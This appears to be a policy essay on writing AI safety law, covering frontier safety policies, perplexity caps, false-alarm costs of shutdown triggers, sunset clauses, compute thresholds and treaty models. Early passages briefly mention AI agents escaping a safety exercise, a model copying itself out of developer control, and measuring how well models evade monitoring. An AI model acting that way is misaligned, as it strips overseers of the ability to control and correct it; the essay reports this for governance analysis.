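By 2026 the leading American developers all had frontier AI safety policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes those at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each policy sets levels of dangerous capability, names the people who decide, and firmly commits the company to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can restrict further development or release.

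These triggers are weak compared with a statute's, because the developer runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and can rewrite the policy. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's terms let it lower the required safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. This is defensible, since one company's restraint may achieve little if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. But it makes the commitment weakest in a race, when outsiders would most want it to hold.

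The policies also sort dangers into separate categories. Mengesha gives examples of cases with no explicit trigger, including a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's safety exercise in July 2026 came fairly close to this case.

The Californian and New York laws require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers still write those frameworks themselves. The European code goes a little further. It calls for developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will reach it, which gives the authorities some warning.

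The food-labelling act of 1990 had a stronger version of the same idea. Shops could label raw fruit, vegetables and fish under voluntary guidelines, but the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' edition of the federal code required the health secretary to check whether they did. If too few complied, the secretary had to propose compulsory rules at once and make them final six months later. An official outside the industry made the finding, and the shops could not change what followed. An AI statute could likewise leave companies' safety policies voluntary for as long as the Office finds every two years that developers are following them.

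### Perplexity as a speed limit

A threshold trigger also needs something to measure. Proposals so far have mostly used training compute, but compute thresholds become outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same number of operations. On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

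Their yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had explained eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants companies to compare their models by it and base shared safety standards on it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. To score it, the developer takes a text that the model has never seen and averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next:

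log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(fragment *i*, given everything before it)

A lower score, also called the loss, means better prediction. OpenAI measures it on private computer code after the first stage of training, when the model can predict text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely text fragments, and the later model's to a choice among 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

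Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with less compute, the perplexity doesn't change, so the model still counts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment making this point from a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which rewards a model for good answers. A table in the Japanese outlet oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his figures. OpenAI's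 GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that a company could change the measured loss without changing what the model can do, by adjusting the mix of training data or the format of the test. A cap on loss would also push companies to focus on reinforcement learning instead, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in how any limit works, but the figures on o3 are hard to dismiss for that reason.

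In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would still slow progress. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to them, because companies under a cap would work much harder on the later stages. Still, halving the speed would give regulators a good deal of time, and Kaplan's objections don't rule that out.

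The rest of the trigger has larger gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, say who would check it, or say what happens if a company ignores it. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't comparable to 0.76 at Anthropic. No one knows at what loss a model becomes too capable to monitor, either. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

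Companies split text into fragments in different ways, so a regulator could make their models' scores comparable by measuring loss per character on a secret test text. Loss would still miss what reinforcement learning adds. Perplexity is therefore a poor trigger for an automatic halt but a reasonable one for an inspection. If a model's loss fell below a set figure, outside evaluators would test what the finished model can do. Kaplan also wants several measures, including how well a model evades monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and supports placing evaluators inside the companies.

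### What a false alarm costs

Any measure will sometimes be wrong, and a drafter can estimate how much error a trigger can tolerate. Suppose companies send the Office 1,000 incident reports, of which 50 (5%) are true emergencies. A trigger that catches 90% of the emergencies and also fires on 10% of the other 950 reports will fire correctly 45 times and falsely 95 times. Only about 32% of its 140 firings are for true emergencies.

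Even a trigger that is right nine times out of ten can produce more false alarms than real ones, because ordinary incidents are so much more common than crises.

Now suppose that each firing automatically shuts the model down. Let *H* be the harm that the shutdown averts in a true emergency, less what the shutdown itself costs, and let *C* be the cost of a false stop. The trigger pays for itself if

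45 × *H* > 95 × *C*, or *H* > 2.1 × *C*

so the harm averted has to exceed about 2.1 times the cost of a false stop. (Without subtracting the cost of the shutdown from *H*, the figure is 3.1.)

That bar can be hard to meet even when lives are at stake, because *H* covers only the harm that the shutdown prevents. If the hackers can switch to another company's model within an hour, or already have an open-weight copy on their own machines, the shutdown prevents very little. *C* can be very large for a model that millions of people and businesses use every day.

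The result also depends heavily on the 5% share of true emergencies. If only 1% of reports are true emergencies, the same trigger produces 9 real firings and 99 false ones, and the bar rises to 11. At 20%, the bar falls to about 0.4. The invented rule requires companies to report any attack in which a model played a part, which is good for learning but will bring in many minor cases. The reporting duty should therefore stay broad, and the shutdown trigger should be much narrower. If companies learn to game the trigger so that it misses half of the true emergencies it would have caught, the bar doubles to 4.2.

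A milder first step has to clear the same ratio, but the amounts are much smaller. In invented units:

| Automatic measure | Cost of a false alarm | Harm it must avert in a true emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve all records | 1 | 2.1 |
| Block the accounts involved for three days | 10 | 21 |
| Shut the model down for thirty days | 100 | 211 |

Blocking the hackers' accounts might stop most of an attack with a tenth of the disruption of a full shutdown. If so, blocking the accounts would easily meet its threshold, while the full shutdown would not.

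The first step also gives the Office time to check. Suppose it investigates all 140 firings during those three days, and its investigators, like the trigger, recognise 90% of true emergencies and mistake 10% of the others for one. They would confirm about 40 real cases and 10 false ones. About 81% of the shutdowns would then be justified, and a shutdown would be worthwhile even if the harm it averted were only a quarter of the harm caused by a false stop. This assumes that the investigators don't repeat the trigger's mistakes, so they need evidence of their own, such as the hospital's records as well as the company's. But the Office would miss four or five more true emergencies, and an attack that doesn't depend on the blocked accounts would run for three more days.

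Another reason to start gently is that most incident reports come from the company whose model is involved. If a report automatically shuts down the company's main product, the company's lawyers will find reasons to think the incident didn't qualify.

For the invented rule, this suggests replacing the single emergency sentence with a sequence:

> (a) If a company has reason to believe that a covered model helped disable a service named in clause 1, it shall at once preserve all relevant records, tell the Office, and block the accounts involved for three days. (b) If the Office finds within those three days that the model probably contributed substantially, it may suspend access to the model for up to thirty days. It may exempt hospitals and other essential users. (c) The company may ask a court to lift the suspension at any time. (d) Each year the Office shall publish how many reports it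 received, how many led to a suspension, and how many of those proved to be true emergencies.

The duties in (a) begin automatically, but an official must decide whether to use the power that (b) makes available. The Office has up to three days to make its finding, so it can do so within the hour if investigators think an attack could spread too fast for a three-day inquiry.

Paragraph (d) matters because all the percentages above are guesses, and nobody will have better ones until the Office has handled real incidents. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it. After a few needless suspensions, companies will ask the legislature to repeal the whole power. With the published figures, legislators could narrow the trigger instead.

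## Correcting a crude rule after the crisis

Yearly figures on false alarms help only if the legislature acts on them, and legislatures are slow to revise a law passed in a crisis. The US Congress separated ordinary banking from investment banking in the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 and ended the separation in 1999. Romano writes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that ending it took decades despite substantial agreement about the law's faults. The act was only 37 pages long, so even a short law can be hard to correct.

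Lock-in has several causes, and the most basic is the number of people who can block a change. Amending an American statute takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Anyone who controls one of these steps can stop an amendment, including someone who agrees the rule is bad but wants something in return.

Companies that have already paid to comply also have much less reason to campaign for repeal, and may benefit if the rule keeps smaller rivals out. For example, large and small companies disagreed about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened accounting rules after the corporate scandals of 2002.

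Agencies hire people with the skills a rule calls for, and those people then have a career interest in keeping it. In the late 1970s, 35 US states passed laws requiring periodic reviews that could close their agencies. The reviews closed some agencies, but no major ones. The public also loses interest, as it did after Britain's ban on dangerous dogs, and few legislators gain anything by returning to the subject.

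### Romano against Coffee

Romano, who teaches law at Yale, thinks crisis laws go wrong because legislators write them in the weeks after a crash, before anyone knows what caused it. Congress uses proposals that already exist. For example, Sarbanes-Oxley required public companies to certify their internal controls (their checks against error and fraud) and to have an auditor confirm the certification. Congress took this requirement from a 1991 banking law, and Romano says nobody considered whether it suited public companies of every size and type.

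Romano treats the ready-made proposal as the source of the error, which is a problem for anyone who keeps a draft ready for a crisis. The diffusion studies suggested that a rule modelled on a familiar system is easier to adopt, but the internal-controls rule shows that the familiar system may have been built for a different problem.

More time and expertise would not necessarily have helped. Central bankers usually negotiated the Basel accords on bank capital over several years, with much less press attention than Congress gets in a crisis. In Romano's account, the accords still encouraged banks around the world to hold the mortgage assets that collapsed in 2007. Romano proposes letting crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress re-enacts them. By then people should know more about the crisis and the law's effects.

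Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, interprets the same history in the opposite way. He argues that banks usually get their way because they are fewer and much better funded than investors, who are scattered and each have too little at stake to organise. After a crash, an ambitious politician can take up the investors' cause and win. Once attention fades, agencies carry out the law half-heartedly, enforcement softens and Congress trims the statute. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that crisis laws contain flaws but thinks lobbying usually removes them quickly. If he is right, an expiry date reopens the whole law when the industry is the only group still paying attention.

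Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby in quiet times too, and that businesses often disagree among themselves. She also sees a contradiction in Coffee's position. If the industry dominates the agencies, they can't be trusted to repair the law, and a public vote in Congress would be harder to capture than a technical proceeding. That is a good reason to prefer Congress to the agencies for repairs, but it doesn't answer the worry that Congress may not vote at all.

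The cases partly support each side. Exempting the smallest companies from the auditor's check on internal controls took eight years and an act of Congress, which is hard to reconcile with Coffee's claim that flaws disappear quickly. But within two years, regulators had significantly relaxed the executive pay rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

Dodd-Frank's threshold for strict supervision of large banks supports both of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives it as $250 billion in assets, but the act originally set it at $50 billion and Congress raised it in 2018. Even Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, had come to think $50 billion was too low, so raising it was partly a correction, though a slow one. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, was below the new threshold when it failed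 in March 2023. People still dispute how much the change contributed to the failure.

Broader research hasn't settled the argument. Romano (2024) finds that financial laws passed after crises differ significantly in regulatory impact from those passed in calm times, but Coffee would expect that too. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) offers an alternative to Romano's account that emphasizes coalitions and chance more than panic.

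In these few cases, a mistake was more likely to be fixed quickly if it cost a well-organised group money. Small companies waited eight years for a fix, and British dog owners still don't have one. The largest AI developers are few, rich and well organised, so a rule that is too strict for them probably won't last. No comparable group is pressing to repair a rule that misses a new danger. Strengthening an AI law therefore needs more help than weakening it, which is an argument against automatic expiry.

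### What expiry dates did in practice

Sunset clauses probably make a law easier to pass. After September 11, Congress put expiry dates on three of the most controversial changes to surveillance law. Liu (2021) suggests in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that this may have been a response to worries about civil liberties. Two of the changes came from the PATRIOT Act of 2001. One allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage inquiry. The third, from 2004, allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group.

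| Expiry date | What Congress did | Change to the powers |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2005 | Extended them briefly, then until the end of 2009 | Investigators had to state facts showing that the records were relevant, and a senior FBI official had to approve requests for library records |
| December 31, 2009 | Extended them four times, for between two months and four years | None that Liu mentions |
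| June 1, 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then renewed them in the USA FREEDOM Act | New limits on surveillance |
| December 15, 2019 | Extended them for three months | None |
| March 15, 2020 | Nothing | The powers expired |

Two of these deadlines produced real corrections. The 2015 correction was due at least as much to Edward Snowden as to the deadline. His leaks in 2013 revealed that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. The deadline gave critics leverage, because supporters of the powers needed their votes, but the information came from the leaks. In 2011, before the leaks, Congress had renewed the same section for four years. This agrees with Kysar (2011), who argues that sunset provisions don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

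The powers finally lapsed during a rush of coronavirus legislation, as *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020) describes, so the lapse hardly looks like a considered judgment. The pandemic helped to end powers that an earlier emergency had created. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed them as expired four years later. Investigators can still use them for investigations that began, or offences that took place, before the expiry date.

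A more recent case reflects worse on sunset clauses. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share data about cyber threats with the government or one another. Both parties and the Trump administration support it, and 35 business groups are lobbying for a ten-year renewal. But it has lapsed twice since its original ten-year term ended, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

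Congress now renews the law for a few months at a time in spending bills. As of December 5, 2026, it is due to expire again on December 11. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal if it included his amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

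An expiry date doesn't change who can block legislation, but it does change who benefits from that power. Before the deadline, a hostile committee chair can only stop improvements to the law, but once the deadline arrives, he can end the law by blocking its renewal or demand concessions for renewing it. This differs somewhat from what Coffee feared, because the industry wants the law renewed, and it also falls short of the careful second look that Romano hoped for.

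The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. The February renewal also applied retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A lapse in an AI law would be harder to repair. If a developer released an untested open-weight model during a six-week gap, the legislature couldn't recall it by renewing the law retroactively.

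### Reviews that force a vote

Romano's proposal has parts that these two laws lacked. The statute would list the questions for the review, such as whether the law had made banks safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of independent experts would carry out the review with its own budget, which could come from a levy on the industry. If the committees did nothing with the panel's recommendation, it would go automatically to a vote of the full chamber, making it much harder for a committee chair who opposed the bill to stall.

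A legislature can appoint the panel and promise the vote without giving the law an expiry date, so the law continues if the vote fails. Companies that want repeal get a hearing, but they have to win a majority. The promise isn't perfectly secure, because each chamber of Congress can change its own procedures. Some legislators will also support a new power only if it is temporary.

Clause 5 of the invented core lets the Office's whole power lapse after four years, which exposes hospital protection to an unrelated quarrel like the one over social media. A safer version would keep the expiry date only for the power that worries people most:

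> (a) After four years an independent panel, paid from the levy, shall report how many dangerous models the tests have caught, how many harmless ones they have delayed, and what they have cost. (b) Both chambers shall vote on its recommendations within ninety days. The duty to test continues unless the legislature repeals it. (c) The power to suspend a released model expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. A suspension already in force continues for its full term.

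If the legislature neglects the renewal in (c), the country loses an emergency power but keeps the tests. The extra year gives legislators time to read the panel's report before they decide.

### Definitions that only a legislature can change

A review every four years is too slow for definitions and numbers that go out of date in months. The cyber law has this problem too. Its definitions don't specifically address AI or explicitly cover the computers that run pipelines and dams, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Daniel thinks the old wording could stretch to cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but would like new definitions. An agency with the power to update the definitions could have added these systems years ago. Congress has kept that power to itself and, in a year of repeated deadlines, has changed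 little except the law's expiration date.

The compute thresholds in AI law raise the same question about a single number. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one of the two main thresholds, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act set the other. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In early 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* placed the European threshold at the frontier of the time and the American one above it.

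President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York put its number into their own laws:

| Law | Threshold | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10<sup>26</sup> | The commerce secretary |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup>, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the state's technology department |
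| New York, RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup>, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Probably only the legislature |

The order was the easiest of the four to update and also the easiest to abolish, since a new president could end it with a signature.

The European arrangement is the most flexible of those still in force. The Commission can change the figure or add other measures by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that needs no new statute. This power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The figure also creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest by arguing that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the figure. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting the figure, and reports a recommendation to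 raise it to 10<sup>26</sup> and review it periodically. In September 2026 *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10<sup>25</sup> as the figure in force.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given a state agency similar power to reset the compute threshold starting in 2027. Newsom then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, who advised policymakers to provide ways to update a threshold's value and, if necessary, replace the measure itself. Under SB 53, the technology department can only recommend changes, and no one has to vote on them. New York's financial services department can make rules, but it isn't clear that it can use them to change a number set by statute.

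### Why a fixed number goes wrong in two directions

Developers use more compute every year, so more models cross any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in April 2025 and two above 10<sup>26</sup>. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup> (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10<sup>26</sup> (range 45 to 148).

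Better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with less compute, so it can fall below a threshold that it would once have exceeded. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that this will soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

Newer methods widen the gap. *Beyond Training*, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to reach frontier ability while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing one, or let the finished model compute for longer on each answer. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Neither the AI Act's threshold nor the revoked order's counts the computation a model uses to answer. By Scher and colleagues' estimate,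 DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, falls below both thresholds.

Suppose a country has 40 AI developers when it adopts a training compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest models of two developers used more than that, those of eight used between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, and those of the other thirty used between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>. Two years later, every developer uses ten times as much compute, and better methods have cut the compute needed for any given ability to a tenth. The threshold now covers ten developers instead of two.

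Whether ten is too many or too few depends on what the threshold is for:

| Aim of the law | Developers it should cover after two years | Error if the threshold stays at 10<sup>26</sup> | Threshold that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the two leaders, whose models may have abilities nobody has seen before | 2 | 8 too many | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Catch every model that can do what took 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the start | 40 | 30 too few | 10<sup>25</sup> |

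After another two years, all forty would be above 10<sup>26</sup>, and the old threshold would cover them. But building the original ability would then take only 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a newcomer with a small budget could do it without being covered.

Raising the threshold corrects the first error and lowering it corrects the second, so an agency that may move it in only one direction can correct only one of them. A law with both aims needs two thresholds, perhaps a rising one for close supervision of the leading developers and a falling one for release tests. The revenue condition in California and New York suits the first aim, because it spares small developers the heaviest duties as compute use grows, but it doesn't help with the second.

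### Indexes and limits on the direction of change

An indexed threshold moves by formula, without anyone having to decide to change it. To keep watch on the leading developers, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the previous year's largest model, so the threshold would rise as the industry grew. But the formula needs accurate reports, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking them. One enormous training run could also raise the threshold so far that the law no longer covered any other developer.

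A spending threshold is already a rough measure, because $100 million buys more operations each year as chips improve. The amount of compute needed to reach the invented rule's threshold therefore rises over time, which is the wrong direction for a law about attacks on hospitals.

A formula for lowering the threshold would have to account for progress in algorithms. Researchers can measure this with effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for gains in efficiency. But somebody has to estimate those gains, and companies near the threshold would contest every estimate. It is simpler to let the Office lower the threshold when its own tests show that models trained with less compute have become dangerous.

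The drafter then has to decide how far the Office may tighten or loosen the rule. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is a useful precedent. The Commission may remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Coffee's cycle is a reason to make loosening harder in this way, because the pressure on an agency after a crisis comes mostly from the companies it regulates. But Romano's argument still counts against forbidding it altogether, because the original figure was a guess.

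For the invented rule, both points suggest asking for evidence in either direction:

> (a) The Office may test any model available to the public. If a model below the $100 million limit gives a beginner substantial help, the Office may lower the limit far enough to cover similar models, but by no more than three-quarters in one year. (b) The Office may raise the limit only if every model it tested in the previous two years that cost less than the new limit has passed. (c) The Office shall publish its evidence six months before either change takes effect.

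The cap in (a) gives small developers some warning, but it can't be too tight. If the Office could at most halve the limit each year, the limit would be $25 million after two years. At the pace in the example, an ability that cost $100 million at the start would by then cost $10 million or less. If the Office could cut the limit by three-quarters each year, the limit could fall to about $6 million, low enough to cover a $10 million model. The six months' notice in (c) is riskier, because a cheap model may already be on sale when the Office discovers what it can do. The Office would need its separate power to suspend a released model during the notice period, and the drafter should extend that power to models below the limit that have failed a test.

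## Treaties made of a short framework and later protocols

A legislature can let an agency lower a threshold for every company in the country, but nobody has that power over countries. A treaty binds only the governments that ratify (formally accept) it, often after a vote in parliament. An amendment normally binds only the governments that ratify it too. If sixty countries had put the $100 million limit in a treaty, lowering it for all of them could take sixty more ratifications, and some countries would never ratify.

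Diplomats often start with a framework convention, a treaty that states an aim, imposes few duties and sets up regular meetings of the parties (the countries that have ratified it). The parties later add protocols, which are separate treaties with specific duties. A country can belong to the convention without joining its protocols. Technical matters go into annexes, which the parties can usually change more easily than the treaty itself.

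Governments may sign the convention, take the credit and never write the protocols. Defenders of the method usually cite the ozone treaties, in which the Montreal Protocol of 1987 followed the Vienna Convention of 1985.

### How the ozone treaties tightened

By the early 1980s scientists suspected that CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments could not agree to limit CFCs, but in March 1985 they agreed on the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. It requires parties to take "appropriate measures", do research and exchange information, without limiting any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

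The convention was only partly responsible for this. It did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after the protocol was finished. Governments also passed a resolution alongside the convention in 1985 that kept the talks on a protocol going, and this resolution probably mattered more than the convention's articles.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The last cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. As with the Iran snapback, countries that wanted to stop the measure had to win a vote.

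Halving CFC use turned out to be far too little, but the protocol has an unusual provision that lets the parties "adjust" the schedule for any chemical it already controls. They try for consensus, and if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough. Since 1992 that vote has had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* makes these decisions binding on all parties, normally six months after they receive notice. This includes countries that voted against the adjustment, and no parliament has to ratify it.

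The parties first used this power in London on June 29, 1990. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) replaced the halving with a complete phase-out and took effect on March 7, 1991. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties moved the end of CFC production in rich countries from 2000 to 1996, and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that this change also bound every party. The UN environment programme's list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, includes further rounds from 1995 and 1997.

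The ozone treaties therefore have four levels of difficulty:

| What the parties want to change | Vote, if consensus fails | Ratification | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Vienna Convention | Three-quarters | By three-quarters of the parties | Those that ratify |
| The Montreal Protocol, for example to add a chemical | Two-thirds | By two-thirds of its parties, unless the text sets another number | Those that ratify |
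| A technical annex | Same as for the treaty it belongs to | None | Every party that does not object within six months |
| The schedule for a chemical already covered | Two-thirds | None | Every party |

As a safeguard on the procedure in the third row, the Vienna Convention restricts annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. Parties therefore cannot use an annex to impose a new political duty on governments that miss the deadline for objecting.

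Adjustments can only change the controls on chemicals already listed. The London meeting also added new substances, which required an amendment that came into force seventeen months after the adjustments. HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs, don't harm ozone but do warm the climate, and controlling them also required an amendment, the Kigali Amendment. Wilkinson and colleagues credit both the early draft and the informal talks held alongside the official ones, in which countries could try out positions without being held to them. But this preparation shortened only the negotiation. Governments adopted the amendment in October 2016, it took effect in January 2019 for those that had ratified it, and the United States joined in 2022.

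A treaty that limited AI training by compute could copy the adjustment clause and lower its threshold every year. The clause would not reach newer methods that get around a training threshold, because those would be the equivalent of new chemicals. Drafters would do better to define the treaty's scope by what a model can help people do, and leave the choice of measure to the part that the parties can adjust.

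Ozone was also an easier problem than AI. A few companies made most of the CFCs, inspectors could count the tonnes, and the largest producers came to see that they could sell substitutes. Compute is concentrated too, but neither the United States nor China expects to profit from replacing it with something safer.

### What Chernobyl produced in five months

The ozone treaties grew over years, mostly under pressure from scientific findings. Nuclear accidents are closer to the crises this kind of drafting is meant for. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. On September 26, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two treaties. One obliges a country to give prompt notice of an accident whose radiation may cross its borders. The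 other sets out how countries request and give help. The notification treaty took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

Much of the treaties' text already existed in two sets of voluntary guidelines from the agency. One, issued in January 1984, covered emergency assistance between countries. The other, issued in January 1985, covered which events to report and what information to exchange. Using these as a basis, government experts agreed on draft treaties in only about four weeks that summer. The guidelines had already dealt with practical questions that can hold up a negotiation for months, such as who directs a foreign rescue team, who pays for it, and whether anyone can sue its members. The experts still had to settle which accidents the duty to notify would cover, and governments had to accept that notification would be mandatory.

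The negotiating states could not agree to cover accidents with nuclear weapons, so the nuclear accident notification treaty makes reporting those voluntary. The five recognised nuclear powers said separately that they would report them. The dispute narrowed the treaty's scope but did not delay anything else.

Both treaties require fairly little, though, since telling neighbouring countries about an accident costs much less than rebuilding a reactor. Wilkinson and colleagues say that Chernobyl pushed countries to adopt binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. This is true of the conventions on notification and assistance, but the treaty on the safety of the power plants themselves came only in 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

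On this evidence, a drafter could reasonably hope to get a duty to report AI accidents adopted within months of a disaster, especially if agencies had already agreed on the forms. Limits on the industry would probably take much longer. In September 2026, the United States accepted a narrow deal with China on AI incidents while rejecting global governance of AI, which fits this pattern.

### When silence counts as consent

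Many governments fail to ratify amendments they do not oppose. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, used to require two-thirds of its parties to accept an amendment before it took effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version between 1966 and 1973, but none ever came into force.

The 1974 version reversed the presumption. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment to the technical chapters takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

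Suppose a treaty has 90 parties, of which 40 accept an amendment, 5 object and 45 never reply. The amendment fails under the old rule, which requires 60 acceptances, but passes under tacit acceptance, where it would take 31 objections to stop it. The results differ because tacit acceptance counts the 45 parties that never replied as accepting.

This mattered after September 11, 2001, when governments feared that terrorists would next attack using a ship or a port. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, ordered a review that November. In December 2002 a conference adopted a new SOLAS chapter and a security code, which require ships and ports to assess their weak points, write security plans and appoint someone to carry them out. The rules took effect on July 1, 2004. Like the ozone treaties, the code has layers, with one part that is compulsory and another that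 gives guidance.

Adoption took fifteen months, longer than after Chernobyl. The drafters had less to start from, mainly some 1986 guidance that followed the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, and their rules demanded more. The advantage came after adoption, because shipowners knew a year and a half ahead when the rules would take effect and did not have to guess whether a hundred parliaments would act.

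Tacit acceptance helps when governments neglect to act, but it does little when they object. Governments had a strong reason not to object to the security code, because the United States had passed its own port security law in November 2002 and could delay or turn away ships that didn't meet security standards. With an AI treaty, the United States might well be the government that objects.

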